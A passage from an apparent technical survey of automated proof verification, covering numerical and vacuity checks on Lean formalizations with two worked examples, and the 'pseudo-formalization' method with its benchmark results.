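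The numerical check was the most precise. All 41 graduate-level statements that it flagged despite a "correct" label had real defects, mostly because the original statement was false. The vacuity check was much less precise, with 8 false alarms among its 12 flags on a set of research-level statements.

Two cases show what the model judges missed. In the first, the source lists the points in one quarter of the complex plane where a function called the Fresnel integral equals zero. It orders them by distance from the origin, but the Lean version assumed that their real parts increased along the list.

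The translation's assumptions contradict each other because they require a list of all the zeros in order of increasing real part, and no such list exists. Distant zeros lie close to the horizontal axis, and each has a mirror image close to the vertical axis, with a tiny real part. Whichever zero comes first on the list, another has a smaller real part. The proof compiled and every model judge accepted the translation, and only the vacuity check flagged it.

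The vacuity check detects contradictory assumptions only if the proof uses the contradiction. If the prover had reached the conclusion without using it, the proof would have failed once the placeholder replaced the conclusion, and the check would have missed the contradiction.

In the second case, the translation was faithful but the original was false. It said that for a suitable function f, one constant C limits the error of every approximation of a certain kind:

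|1 − Σₖ f⁽ᵏ⁾(0) zᵏ / (k! f(0))| ≤ C |z|ᵐ⁺¹

The sum runs from k = 0 to m, and the bound is supposed to hold for every m and every z with |z| ≤ 1. The numerical check found a counterexample, f(z) = eᶻ with m = 1. For positive real z, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = z, so the bound requires C ≥ 1/z. As z approaches 0, 1/z grows without limit, so no constant C is large enough. All the model judges accepted the statement.

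For a verifier of reasoning, a counterexample is more useful than a failed proof attempt because it refutes the false bound instead of leaving it undecided.

These checks also have limited coverage. The numerical check doesn't apply to definitions, limits or infinite sums, and it can miss an error at points it doesn't sample. The full vacuity check needs a finished proof. Mei and Douglas had stated 1,326 of the reference work's 8,833 numbered equations in Lean and verified 641.

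### Pseudo-formalization

Much research mathematics is still impractical to formalize because the libraries lack the necessary definitions. In May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues proposed pseudo-formalization, in which a proof is structured like a formal proof but written entirely in words. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The rewritten proof also records which modules rely on which others, with no circular dependencies, and which assumptions each module inherits from its section.

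Verification takes four steps.

1. A model rewrites the proof. It can then compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module's premises, conclusion and proof, plus the statements of any modules it uses, which it assumes are true. It must also confirm that the conditions for using them hold.
3. A calibration step collects the objections and decides which ones matter, according to a chosen level of strictness. It can also match them to steps in the original proof.
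4. The whole process runs several times, and an error found in any run counts.

In one solution to a 2024 olympiad problem, for example, the proof first shows that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The two claims are far apart in the original, but the rewritten version puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it, and the verifier rejected the lemma.

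The paper also proves that if the modules are short, use few others and aren't deeply nested, the amount of text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof, which is useful because models often do worse on long inputs. But the theorem assumes that a good rewritten version exists, and it doesn't guarantee that a model will write one or judge its modules correctly.

On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared pseudo-formalization with a direct prompt to label every step, using GPT-5.4 mini for both. With eight runs, each approach found about 90% of the incorrect steps, but pseudo-formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

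Removing parts of the method made it worse, but even without the separate module checks it still beat the direct prompt. Rewriting a proof so that its premises are explicit therefore seems to help even when a model reads it all at once. Checking the original steps one at a time did worse than the full method, whether or not the model could see the rest of the solution.

The method also did better on research mathematics. One test used 100 papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. With eight runs, both approaches missed roughly 40% of these errors, but pseudo-formalization found more of them and raised fewer other objections. Some of the other objections may have been valid, since the labels cover only errors that the authors disclosed.

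The other test used 16 proofs from First Proof in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. A single run of the module checks with GPT-5.5 found 66% of them, compared with 54% for the direct prompt. That difference is about three errors, so this result alone is weak evidence. About three quarters of each method's objections were correct. Repeating the module checks raised the share of errors found to 71%, while repeating the direct prompt barely helped.

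Each run also needs far more model calls than a direct prompt, because it includes the rewriting, a check of every module and the calibration. Unlike Lean, the method can't guarantee that a proof is correct, since a language model still judges every module.
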